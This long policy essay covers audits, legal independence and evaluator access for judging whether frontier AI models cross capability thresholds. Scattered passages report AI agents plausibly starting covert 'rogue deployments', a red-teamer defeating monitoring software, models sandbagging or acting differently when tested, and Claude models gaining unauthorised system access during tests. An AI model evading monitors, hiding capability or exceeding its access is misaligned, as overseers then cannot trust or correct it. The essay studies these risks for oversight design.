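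Illinois's audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The law has detailed rules on auditors' competence, conflicts of interest and the publication of their reports, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law's framework requirements, so how much the auditor can find depends heavily on how the developer worded its framework.

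Suppose one developer promises stronger safeguards if a model solves more than 60% of a fixed set of hacking tasks. An auditor who sees a score of 64% and no new safeguards can report a violation. Another developer promises the same safeguards if it judges that a model gives attackers "significant" help. A score of 64% doesn't prove a violation of this promise, and the auditor can confirm little more than that the right people looked at the evidence and signed a decision. A developer that worries about audits therefore has a reason to prefer the vaguer promise.

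Illinois does little to counter this. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* explains that the state encourages disclosures that match industry best practice but does not require them. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) says a developer may also change its framework if it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. If Illinois's audits had existed in August 2026, Anthropic would probably have passed one on its automated-research threshold because it had made the judgment its policy called for and recorded its reasons, even though METR later questioned the result.

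Employees may prove a better source of information than auditors. Illinois requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting process, with monthly updates to the employee who raised a concern and quarterly summaries for officers and directors. An engineer who thought colleagues had stopped testing a model too early could get that concern to the board without waiting for an annual audit.

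### A federal draft with licensed auditors

The most detailed federal proposal on outside auditors is the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a U.S. House discussion draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. It is dated 2 June, the day Trump signed the order that lets the government identify "covered frontier models".

The draft leaves the first determination with developers, who would identify their own risk thresholds and assess their models against them. But it would also let the Commerce Secretary regulate the thresholds and the methods of assessment. The Secretary could therefore replace a company's vaguely worded threshold with one an auditor could test.

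The draft would establish CAISI in statute and give it $100 million a year for three years. CAISI would remain under the Commerce Secretary, who would appoint its director, and the draft gives the director no fixed term or protection from dismissal. CAISI could not publish information from a company without the company's consent, and no government could use that information to regulate the activity it relates to. Read literally, this provision could stop CAISI from acting on its own tests of a model. It also seems to conflict with CAISI's duty to refer problems to the Attorney General, so Congress would need to reconcile the two.

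The main innovation is the "independent verification organization", a private auditor licensed by CAISI's director. Each large developer would have to hire one within a year of the law's enactment, and the auditor would report every six months. It would have a right of access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and would have to disclose any serious limits on that access. Unlike an Illinois auditor, it would also judge whether the developer's framework and safeguards were good enough.

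The standard for "good enough" is whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is likely to bring $20 billion in benefits and a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion. If the safeguards keep the probability of catastrophe at 1%, the expected loss is $10 billion and the model passes. At 3%, the expected loss is $30 billion and it fails. But a model with the same abilities and safeguards would pass at 3% if its benefits were worth $40 billion. The test therefore allows more danger from more valuable models, and it requires an auditor to estimate a probability that nobody knows how to measure. A separate finding on whether the model had crossed a capability threshold would be easier to make and to check.

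The draft comes closest to an outside determination in its rules for revisiting earlier findings. If an auditor concluded from new information or a model's emerging abilities that a favourable finding was no longer valid, the auditor would have seven days to tell CAISI's director. The developer would then have seven days to say what it planned to do, and the auditor would have to sign an opinion on whether the plan was adequate.

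A developer could still reject the auditor's advice. The draft sets fines of up to $1 million a day for offences such as denying an auditor access, but it does not list ignoring a recommendation as an offence. CAISI's director might be able to make some corrective action compulsory through regulations. The public might never hear about the disagreement, because audit reports would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests and the director would publish only aggregate findings.

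Developers would also choose their auditors, although the Gujarat pollution experiment suggests that someone else should. The director could refuse a licence to an auditor that was not independent of the AI industry, and would have to revoke an auditor's licence if models it had verified proved inadequately protected. The threat of revocation gives auditors a reason to avoid missing a threshold crossing, but the draft would also make them immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe.

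The arrangement would expire after three years unless Congress renewed it. During that time, states could not enforce laws that specifically regulate the development of AI models, though they could still regulate models after deployment. That would cast doubt on whether Illinois could enforce at least part of its law, before or soon after its first audits.

### Proposals with more government power

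The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025, proposed by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, would require developers of the largest models to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before deployment or pay at least $1 million a day. It would not require models to pass. In the same year, California's SB 813 proposed letting the state attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models. Its original version gave developers of certified models some protection from lawsuits, which would have given them a strong reason to choose a lenient certifier. SB 813 stalled in committee.

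In June 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a plan for federal oversight. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the evaluator in OpenAI's plan could not block a deployment, while Anthropic's plan, modelled on aviation safety, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed. The institute pointed out that OpenAI's plan depended on threshold definitions and assessing bodies that did not yet exist.

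Anthropic's plan would require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated research, Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). According to The Decoder, the plan would also rate evaluators and assign them to developers to stop companies from shopping for a lenient one. The House draft does not address this problem.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) went further, proposing principles for legislation that include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside developers and government power to block risky training. Developers would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

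A power over training would cover models a company uses only for its own research, which a deployment rule could miss. But officials would have to decide before the model existed, relying on a forecast of its abilities. Someone would also have to decide, for the waiting period, when a model was "much stronger" than the last. If the developer made that decision, the speed limit would have the same weakness as today's safety frameworks.

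### Would regulation serve Anthropic?

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (2026) that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes regulation to suit itself. Amodei had mentioned earlier accusations of this kind in the September essay that preceded the plan. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) supported regulation but objected to the industry policing itself, and noted that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares while its chief executive proposed the rules.

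Compliance costs partly support the charge. If testing and audits cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company with $50 billion in revenue and 10% for one with $500 million. The House draft exempts companies with revenue of $500 million or less from audits, but a company just above that line would spend a far larger share of its revenue on them than Anthropic would.

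The waiting period, however, would hurt the leading company most, because rivals a few months behind could use the time to catch up unless they also had to wait. Anthropic has also declared its own automated-research threshold met, so it would be an early target for rules about automated research. Fear of capture is a much better reason to keep Anthropic from writing the legal definitions or choosing the evaluator than to prefer the present arrangement, under which Anthropic already writes the threshold and applies it to itself.

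### What the Supreme Court decided

American agencies long owed their independence to *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935). The Supreme Court held that President Franklin Roosevelt could not dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) except for the reasons listed in the law: inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. Congress gave similar protection to the leaders of dozens of other agencies, and could once have given it to the leaders of an AI agency.

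In March 2025 President Trump dismissed an FTC commissioner, Rebecca Slaughter, for not fitting the administration's priorities. On 29 June 2026 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the limits on dismissing FTC commissioners were unconstitutional, overruling *Humphrey's Executor*. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, so the president must be able to remove anyone who exercises it. The FTC exercises it by making binding rules, deciding cases against companies and suing them. Limits on dismissing the leaders of an AI agency that wrote thresholds into binding rules or ordered developers to add safeguards would almost certainly be unconstitutional too.

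The Federal Reserve kept its protection the same day. Trump had tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of its governors, over allegations of mortgage fraud. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court voted five to four to let Cook stay in office while the case continued and to uphold the rule that a president may dismiss governors only "for cause". The majority relied on the history of the national banks chartered in 1791 and 1816, which Congress had kept largely free of presidential control.

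This is the only exception so far, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026), and the Court might look for similar precedents from the founding era before allowing another. A Brookings commentary called the Chief Justice's historical account superficial. But arguing that AI is as important as money would not provide a founding-era precedent for an independent AI body.

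The closest precedent for a threshold body may be the outside panel that tested the first American coins, because it applied an exact threshold with an automatic consequence. Under the Coinage Act of 1792, the Chief Justice and several senior officials were to attend a yearly test of the Mint's gold and silver. If the metal fell short of the legal standard by more than one part in 144, they were to certify this to the president, and the Mint officers responsible would lose their right to hold office. The dissenting justices in *Slaughter* cited this panel as an early example of partial independence. The majority replied that most of its members were cabinet officers, whom the president could dismiss, and that the president could have removed even the Chief Justice from the panel.

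Even the Federal Reserve's protection is uncertain. The Court required notice, a chance to respond and a "substantial threshold" for cause, but did not fully define cause. Axios' *The Fed's independence is still on the line* (2026) warned that a future president might find a pretext and follow a more careful procedure.

### Could a body that only makes findings be protected?

The Court left some room for offices without executive power. It referred to an earlier case that distinguished the power to sue from powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which can help Congress make laws. Morgan Lewis (2026) noted that agencies with more limited functions might therefore be treated differently. A board that tested models and published its findings would have a respectable argument for protection.

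The argument weakens once the law attaches consequences to a finding. In 1985 Congress set yearly limits on the federal deficit. If the forecast deficit exceeded the limit by enough, the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, reported how much to cut from each programme, and the president had to order those cuts. The Supreme Court struck this down in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986). It held that the Comptroller General was executing the law, and that an official removable only by Congress could not do so. Congress then gave the job to the White House budget director, whom the president can dismiss.

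A protected board could estimate whether a model had crossed a capability threshold, much as the Comptroller General estimated the deficit. If its finding automatically forced a developer to stop training, a court could easily conclude that the board was executing the law. Congress could instead require the Commerce Secretary to respond publicly to each finding within, say, two weeks, and leave the Secretary free to disagree. The board might then keep its protection, but the Secretary would make the final decision.

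### The remaining routes to independence

Congress can still give officials fixed terms, as long as the president can remove them early. A six-year term would make a dismissal more conspicuous but wouldn't prevent it. Rules that require a president to explain a dismissal are also weak. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general, who investigate misconduct inside agencies, without giving Congress the 30 days' notice the law required. A federal judge later ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the officials.

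*Slaughter* did not settle whether Congress may still protect some lower-ranking officials, appointed by a department head, from being fired without cause. The Court had twice allowed such protections, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). A chief evaluator at CAISI with narrow technical duties might qualify, but Congress would be relying on precedents that the Court could soon overrule.

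Voting rules are more legally secure. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could require a quorum or a supermajority before an agency acts. For an AI board, the law could treat a model above a certain size as having crossed a threshold unless four of the board's five members voted that it had not. If a president dismissed two members, the remaining three could not clear any such model, and the Senate could refuse to confirm compliant replacements.

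Requiring four votes to clear a model would cause more false alarms. Suppose each member judges correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others. With a simple majority, the board would wrongly clear about 6% of the models that had crossed the threshold. With the four-vote rule, it would wrongly clear less than 1%, but false alarms would rise from about 6% to 26% of the models that had not crossed. If a missed crossing does nine times as much harm as a false alarm, the stricter rule is worthwhile only for models with more than about a 31% chance of having crossed. It would therefore suit a small group of the most worrying models, but it would be a poor rule to apply to every release.

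Expert advisory committees are easy to create and replace. The House draft provides for expert panels, but they would advise CAISI's director only on auditors' licences. In June 2025 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises the government on vaccines. Members of a committee on AI thresholds would have very little protection from dismissal, but they could still help protect the public by publishing an awkward finding before they lost their seats.

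An office that reported to Congress would be much safer from the president. Only Congress can remove the Comptroller General, who serves a single 15-year term. A similar office could test models and publish determinations, and a law could give it access to developers' records. Under *Bowsher*, however, it could not impose duties on developers. Congress could also close the office by withdrawing its funding, as it did in 1995 with the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science for more than two decades.

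A law could also use private evaluators under government supervision. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld a system in which a private company estimates how much money a telecommunications fund needs and a federal agency makes the final decision. A licensed evaluator could similarly propose that a model had crossed a threshold, and CAISI could adopt or reject the proposal. The president could not dismiss the evaluator's staff, but could dismiss the officials who controlled its licence. If the law listed narrow grounds for revoking a licence and let the evaluator challenge a revocation in court, the evaluator would have more security than most federal officials now have. The House draft lists grounds, but the last is a catch-all for any evaluator that cannot verify adequate safeguards.

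| Route | Who can remove the decision-makers? | Could their finding bind a developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Federal agency with fixed terms | President | Yes |
| Expert advisory committee | Usually the head of the agency it advises | No |
| Office of Congress | Congress | No |
| Licensed private evaluator | Its own board, though officials could revoke its licence | Only if an official adopts it |
| State board | Depends on the state | Yes, within the state's powers |

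*Slaughter* concerns the president's powers, so it does not stop a state from protecting its own officials. California's governor appoints members of the state's Public Utilities Commission to staggered six-year terms but cannot dismiss them. The legislature can remove a member for incompetence, neglect of duty or corruption, by a two-thirds vote in both houses. California could try to create a similar board for AI, with power to make binding determinations about models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, all headquartered in the state. The board would lack the NSA's classified knowledge, and developers would probably challenge its authority over products they sell nationwide. The House draft would also bar it, for at least three years, from regulating how companies develop models, so it would have to make its determinations at deployment.

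## How much access would a determining body need?

A body can have the legal authority to decide whether a model has crossed a capability threshold but lack the evidence to do so, and the access it needs depends on the threshold. To find out whether a model can break into hardened networks, it mainly needs access to the model before release and without safety filters. To find out whether AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's research, it needs access to the company's records and staff, because an outsider could use the best public model for months without learning how quickly the company was building the next one.

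### A ladder of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access into three parts: the model, information about it, and time to test it. With "black-box" access, evaluators can only send requests and read the answers. "Grey-box" access also shows them some of the calculations inside the model. "White-box" access lets them inspect all of those calculations and train the model further. These three levels describe access to the model well, but some thresholds also require evidence about the company.

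| Access | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Public product | Whether the model is dangerous even with safeguards on | Whether it failed a task through inability or because of a filter |
| Version without safety filters | Whether it can hack hardened systems or give detailed help with a weapon | Whether it held back, or would do better after more training |
| The model's reasoning, and the ability to train it further | Whether it refused or cheated, and what a thief could turn it into | Whether the company has a stronger model |
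| Unreleased models | Whether a model in internal use has crossed a hacking or weapons threshold | How much AI speeds up the company's research |
| Internal records and staff | Whether the company's research has accelerated, and why | Anything the company didn't record and its staff won't discuss |

If the public product carries out a dangerous attack, the evaluator has strong evidence of a crossing, but a failure shows little. Besides filters, ordinary products have limits on how many requests a user can send, and Charnock and colleagues warn that these can leave evaluators with too few attempts for a statistically reliable result. If a model completes an attack once in every 50 attempts on average, an evaluator with 10 attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no success, and that chance falls below 2% with 200 attempts. Even such a low success rate matters, because a criminal who can tell whether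 an attack has worked can keep trying.

A determining body could largely establish whether a model has crossed a hacking threshold by testing it with its filters removed, as AISI did with OpenAI's Astra models. Such tests would be less conclusive for Google DeepMind's cyberattack level, which compares the expected harm with that in a world without generative AI. The body would also need to know what attackers can already do, which it could not learn from the model or the company's files.

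Most advanced models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text can help an evaluator distinguish a real limit from a refusal or a deliberately poor performance, but only if the evaluator knows how the developer trained the model. METR relied on this written reasoning in a study of four companies because it had private information about the models' design. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), each company's most capable model could not carry out long chains of reasoning without writing them down. The companies also said they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible.

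Without filters, a model may still refuse requests or answer cautiously because it was trained to. Someone who stole the model could train it to stop doing this. An evaluator who can also train the model further can better estimate the damage a thief could do.

CSET's *When AI Builds AI* notes that developers often use new models for AI research before releasing them. A body that could test only released models might therefore make its finding months too late.

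A threshold for automated AI research requires a different kind of evidence. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes more than a dozen measures, including how researchers spend their time, how a company divides its computing power, and how much of its research spending goes on capital rather than people. Outsiders can estimate headcount and computing use from public sources, but most of the other measures require the company's help. The paper recommends using several measures together. A fall in headcount, for instance, could mean that AI was doing the work or that the company was short of money.

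An evaluator can have access to a company's records or its models without having both. In the autumn of 2026, METR had records at Anthropic but no models, so it had to trust Anthropic's scores for the models that mattered most. AISI tested OpenAI's unreleased model without records, but it had most of what it needed for a hacking threshold.

### Why weak access hides dangerous abilities

A capability evaluation gives a lower bound on what a model can do. A model that completes an attack without cheating has the capability, but one that fails might still succeed with different prompts, different tools or more computing time. Poor elicitation lowers the score without changing the model's ability, so it tends to cause missed crossings rather than false alarms. Better access can also prevent some false alarms, as Charnock and colleagues point out, because evaluators can repeat surprising tests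 and interpret the results with more knowledge of the model.

The value of a reassuring result depends on how likely the tests were to find a problem. Let p be the probability, before testing, that the model has crossed the threshold, and let d be the probability that the tests would detect a crossing if there was one. If the tests never cause a false alarm, then after they find nothing,

probability of a crossing = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

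If p is 0.3 and good access makes d equal to 0.95, a clean test result lowers the probability of a crossing to about 2%. If weak access reduces d to 0.5, the same result lowers it only to about 18%. Society's cut-off in the earlier example was 10%, so the result would justify a finding of "not crossed" with good access but "crossed" with weak access.

The tests would need to detect at least 74% of crossings to bring the probability below 10%, or at least 89% if p started at 0.5. A body therefore needs more access to clear a model that seemed more likely, before testing, to have crossed the threshold.

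Charnock and colleagues suggest that black-box access might be enough for minor updates, while white-box access might suit large jumps in ability or cases where a release decision depends on the results. Release decisions would often depend on a determining body's results, but the body would need white-box access mainly to show that a model had not crossed a threshold. GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's hardest network in all 12 attempts, so inspecting its internal calculations would have added little to the evidence that it could.

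Even complete access cannot guarantee that a finding of "not crossed" is reliable, because models may detect that they are being tested and behave differently. A body should therefore be able to answer "we cannot tell" and say what access it lacked. If it could answer only "crossed" or "not crossed", a developer could get a favourable answer by limiting its access.

### The hidden filters on Claude Fable 5

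Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the model's 319-page system card disclosed that when Anthropic's safeguards detected requests about cutting-edge AI development, they would weaken the model's answers without telling the user. The cybersecurity and biology filters instead displayed a notice and sent the request to a less powerful model.

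The hidden filters prevented anyone testing Fable 5's ability to do AI research from telling whether a poor answer was due to the model's limits or Anthropic's safeguards. For example, an evaluator might set 100 research tasks, of which the model completes 40. If the evaluator knew that a filter had caused 30 of the 60 failures, it could exclude those 30 and report a success rate of 40 out of 70, or 57%. Without that knowledge, it would report 40% and, if the threshold were 50%, wrongly conclude that the model had not crossed it.

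Anthropic estimated that the limits would affect about 0.03% of traffic. They could affect an evaluator of automated research far more often, because the evaluator would send the kind of request the filter was designed to catch. If one request in every thousand concerned frontier AI development, 0.03% of all traffic would equal 30% of those requests.

Anthropic argued that the policy avoided speeding up the work of "the actors most willing to violate these terms", meaning the company's conditions of use. A visible refusal also helps people get round a filter by showing them which wording failed. But Anthropic could have exempted known evaluators without telling anyone else how the filter worked.

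AI researchers, including some who usually agree with Anthropic, objected strongly. By the next day the company had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and promised to make the limits visible. It also warned that users might see more harmless requests blocked. Evaluators can now exclude blocked requests from their scores, but they still need an unfiltered version to learn what the model would have done. They also need a written list of every restriction on the version they receive.

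### What the developer chooses to show

A developer could make a dangerous model look safe without falsifying anything, by showing outsiders only the test runs that the model failed. Suppose a model has crossed a threshold and passes a test of the relevant capability in 80% of runs. If the developer runs the test ten times, there is an 89% chance that it will have at least one failure to show. An outsider who picked a run at random would see a failure only 20% of the time. A determining body would therefore need the complete record of tests, including those the developer abandoned.

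METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, is the widest attempt so far to examine what AI companies don't make public. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR read the unedited reasoning of their most capable internal models, and told it how staff used and monitored those models and how fast AI was progressing. METR assessed each company over a set period, rather than a single model before release, so the study covered models the public could not use.

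METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but could not have made it very hard to shut down. METR had also placed a researcher inside Anthropic for several weeks to act as a misbehaving AI. According to METR's progress report, the researcher disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort, but would have been caught almost at once if the software had also read the researcher's notes. An evaluator could not have learned this by testing a model from outside the company.

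The companies kept a lot of control. Until they approved the use of their private information, they could withdraw without any public announcement. If one had withdrawn because the evidence looked bad, readers would have seen a report on the other three. METR also disclosed the companies' redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions.

METR acknowledged that it sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment, and that it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It explained that its work depends on good relations with the companies, and it called for clearer standards of disclosure in future. These compromises were reasonable for a voluntary pilot, but they would not work for a determining body, because a company facing an adverse finding could leave before the body made it.

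### The EU's wait for Claude Mythos

A public body can struggle to get access to a model even when the developer has agreed to provide it. In April 2026 Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to selected organisations so they could use its hacking ability to find flaws in their own systems. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was not among them.

IAPP reported that Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA representatives, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice, while OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model. In late May, senior Commission officials travelled to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access in person. Anthropic maintained that it needed clearance from the US government before giving foreign governments access, and the US government had reportedly blocked some of its earlier attempts to give more organisations access,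 according to Quartz (2026).

On the last weekend of May, Anthropic told the Commission that it would give ENISA access to Mythos, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* explained that the EU still had to arrange secure access on its side. In June, the US government temporarily required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from Mythos and Fable, IAPP reported. On 1 July, the Commission confirmed that Anthropic's offer had "not yet concretely materialized" as access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

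By 10 September, ENISA had access to a newer model, Mythos 5, which selected partners had been using for three months. ENISA had already received OpenAI's latest models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026).

The think tank CEPS (2026) complained that the EU is "queuing" rather than shaping events when it must ask a private company's permission to examine a threat to its own infrastructure. It called for an AI Office that could evaluate cyber abilities in-house. That would help, but even a public laboratory with excellent staff would have had to wait for access to Mythos. The Commission has since gained the power to demand models from developers, which might have shortened Anthropic's part of the delay had it come earlier. But the Commission cannot order the US government to permit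 an export, so a European determining body would also need an agreement with Washington, preferably before the next urgent case.

### The disputed dismissals at OpenAI

Employees often know which tests a company stopped early or which results surprised their colleagues. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". It said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found that the researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

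The researchers disputed this account. Korbak reported being told that he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the break-in at Hugging Face. Korbak replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni was working with other companies on preserving the ability to monitor AI. The researchers wrote in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups that Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

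OpenAI has not publicly specified what the researchers disclosed, so outsiders cannot tell which account is right. Its position could be reasonable, since a company that lets evaluators in needs to control its secrets and might admit fewer evaluators if staff ignored the rules. But even if OpenAI was justified, the dismissals could discourage honest answers, because an engineer who doesn't know exactly which rule the researchers were dismissed for breaking has a good reason to tell the next evaluator as little as possible. The researchers wrote that they feared communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

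### Why developers limit access

Developers worry about theft, trade secrets and misuse. Even limited access to a model's internal probabilities can let an evaluator work out details of its size and design. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry useful knowledge from one to another. A dishonest evaluator could use an unfiltered model to plan a real cyberattack.

Honest evaluators can cause harm by accident. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the models were running without cyber safeguards and reached the internet because a third party had misconfigured its test environment. Evaluators most need access to the unfiltered version of a model, but that version can also do the most damage if they make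 a mistake.

METR had its own security failures that year, which it disclosed in August (METR, 2026). In March, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a server reachable from the internet, and a flaw in the researcher's AI-written app disabled the login check. An attacker got in, asked one of the agents for the key it used to access AI models, and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. The key worked only for public models, and the researcher had no access to sensitive data.

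METR was slow to notice because its evaluations normally use huge amounts of computing. The developer had also given it free credits, so METR received no bills that would have alerted it and could not set a spending limit on the key. Critics have worried about what free credits do to METR's independence, and in this case they also weakened its security.

In May, attackers who may have wanted access to frontier models tried to break into METR's systems and trick its staff into revealing passwords. During the same period, METR accidentally left unpublished test data exposed, including some sensitive model outputs stored in the wrong place. An independent security researcher found the flaw and reported it. METR found no evidence that the attackers had reached any sensitive data. It has since hired a head of security and separated its public applications from its internal systems.

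These failures give developers reason to be cautious, but they do not justify excluding evaluators. They suggest that evaluators should work on the developer's machines wherever possible, because a developer can cancel a stolen access key but cannot get back a stolen copy of a model.

### Secure rooms, legal powers and protected staff

Other industries already let outsiders examine secrets under supervision. Charnock and colleagues list on-site document rooms, escorts, personnel screening, and temporary accounts that expire automatically. For AI models, a restricted connection can let evaluators run some grey-box and white-box tests without obtaining a copy of the model.

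METR's investigation of the Hugging Face incident used this approach on a small scale. Two METR employees and a contractor worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days and mainly studied one week of events, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (METR, 2026). METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took eleven weeks, so a body ruling on an automated-research threshold could not rely on a short visit.

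Security can conflict with good testing. A log of everything evaluators do helps a developer detect theft, but it also reveals the evaluators' tests to the developer, so the European Commission can require a developer to turn such logs off. Alternatively, someone outside the developer could hold the logs, to be opened only if there was evidence of theft or misuse.

Legal powers matter most when a developer does not want to cooperate. But a power to demand documents is of little use if the developer never created them, so a law for automated-research thresholds should also say what developers must record. Chan and colleagues' measures would be a good starting point. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting of some of these measures, possibly as industry-wide totals. Totals would protect trade secrets, but a determining body could not use them to find that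 a particular developer had crossed a threshold.

Employees need protection before they come forward. A law could let them tell the determining body anything relevant to a threshold without asking their employer. If the employer later dismissed them, the law could require it to prove it had another reason. The body would have to keep what they said confidential; otherwise, developers would have good reason to complain about leaks. Such a law might not have changed the outcome at OpenAI, but it would have given both sides a clearer rule to argue about.

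### What open weights make easier

With an open-weight model, evaluators can remove the developer's filters and do further training themselves. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists the organization's published model evaluations, including three conducted with no company involvement. All three covered open-weight Chinese models, from DeepSeek and Qwen.

Open-weight models can also help evaluators interpret weaker tests of closed ones. An evaluator could test an open-weight model with its usual restrictions, train the restrictions away and test it again. If its score rose from 40% to 60%, a closed model that scored 40% in its public form might also be capable of much more. The closed model's gap could be very different, but 20 points would be a better estimate than assuming no gap.

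Open weights do not show a determining body the developer's internal records, the pace of its research or any stronger model it has kept back. If the threshold is meant to prevent release, the body would usually still need the model before the developer published it, because the developer cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

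## Are there enough evaluators, and can they keep pace with new models?

Evaluators with full access still need enough people and time to use it. METR's assessment of Anthropic's research took about two and a half full-time people 78 days. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 and published the system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, 75 days later. A determining body working at METR's pace would still have been studying one model when the next appeared. Today's evaluators can examine a few important models closely but would struggle to cover every frontier developer, and their tests are becoming too easy for new models about as fast as they can build harder ones.

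### People and money

Repeating the 78-day assessment without a break at five developers would take 12 or 13 people, about half of the 25 technical staff METR lists on its website. For a single threshold, Gyges was therefore too pessimistic in concluding that METR, with about 35 employees, could not even record what Anthropic's thousands of employees are doing, let alone check it. Very small teams can also find a lot. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. But METR already has six people inside Anthropic, and a body responsible for every threshold would also need specialists in biology and hacking.

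Governments employ more people. AISI had over 100 technical staff in 2025. The EU's AI Office had more than 125 staff that year, though many worked on matters other than frontier models, such as promoting European AI.

| Organisation | Rough yearly sum | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI's predecessor | $10 million | The most Congress allowed it for 2024 |
| METR | $15 million | What it sought for three lines of work in 2026 |
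| AISI | £66 million (about $90 million) | Its stated annual funding in 2025 |
| CAISI, if the House draft passes | $100 million | Proposed for each of three years |
| Anthropic and Accenture together | $400 million | At least $1 billion each, spread over five years |

In November 2025, METR was seeking about $5 million for each of its three lines of work. By August 2026, it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, so money is no longer its tightest constraint. Anthropic and Accenture expect to invest $2 billion, about 28 times as much, so most of the new money for outside evaluation may come from a developer and its commercial partner. Reuters' *Anthropic, Accenture To Invest $2 Billion in AI Model Evaluation* (2026) noted that Accenture's shares rose 7% in extended trading after the announcement, so investors seem to see a commercial opportunity.

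Public bodies also struggle to match developers' pay. In 2025, AISI advertised technical jobs at up to £145,000 (about $190,000), which is very high for the British civil service. Many of Anthropic's research jobs that year started at around $315,000, not including shares.

### Skills that take years to learn

Elicitation is hard to teach because it depends largely on practical experience with a particular kind of model. An evaluator has to notice when a model fails because its tools broke or its instructions were unclear, and fix the problem without giving away the answer. Few people who know biology or hacking also understand AI models. AISI needed a security firm and the NCSC to help it build and review the Zero Energy network.

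Statistics gets less attention but can decide a result. METR first estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 had about a 50% chance of completing software tasks that take a skilled person around 14.5 hours. After METR corrected a mistake in its statistical model, the estimate fell to about 12 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. If a law had set a threshold at 13 hours, this correction alone would have changed the finding from "crossed" to "not crossed".

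Evaluators' staff often learn these skills at developers, and developers recruit from evaluators. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. The paper that introduced METR's best-known measure, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), lists one author's affiliation as Anthropic but notes that the work was done at METR. Two of the researchers OpenAI dismissed in October had also come from evaluators: Tomek Korbak from AISI and Mikita Balesni from Apollo Research.

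This movement between evaluators and developers spreads knowledge in both directions, and former evaluators may make a developer more willing to listen to outsiders. It also gives an evaluator who hopes for a job at Anthropic a reason to go easy on it. A better remedy than a long ban on moving between the two would be to bar people for perhaps a year from joining a developer whose model they had judged, and to pay them during the wait. Knowledge of how developers train their models goes out of date quickly, and a long ban would discourage people from becoming evaluators at all.

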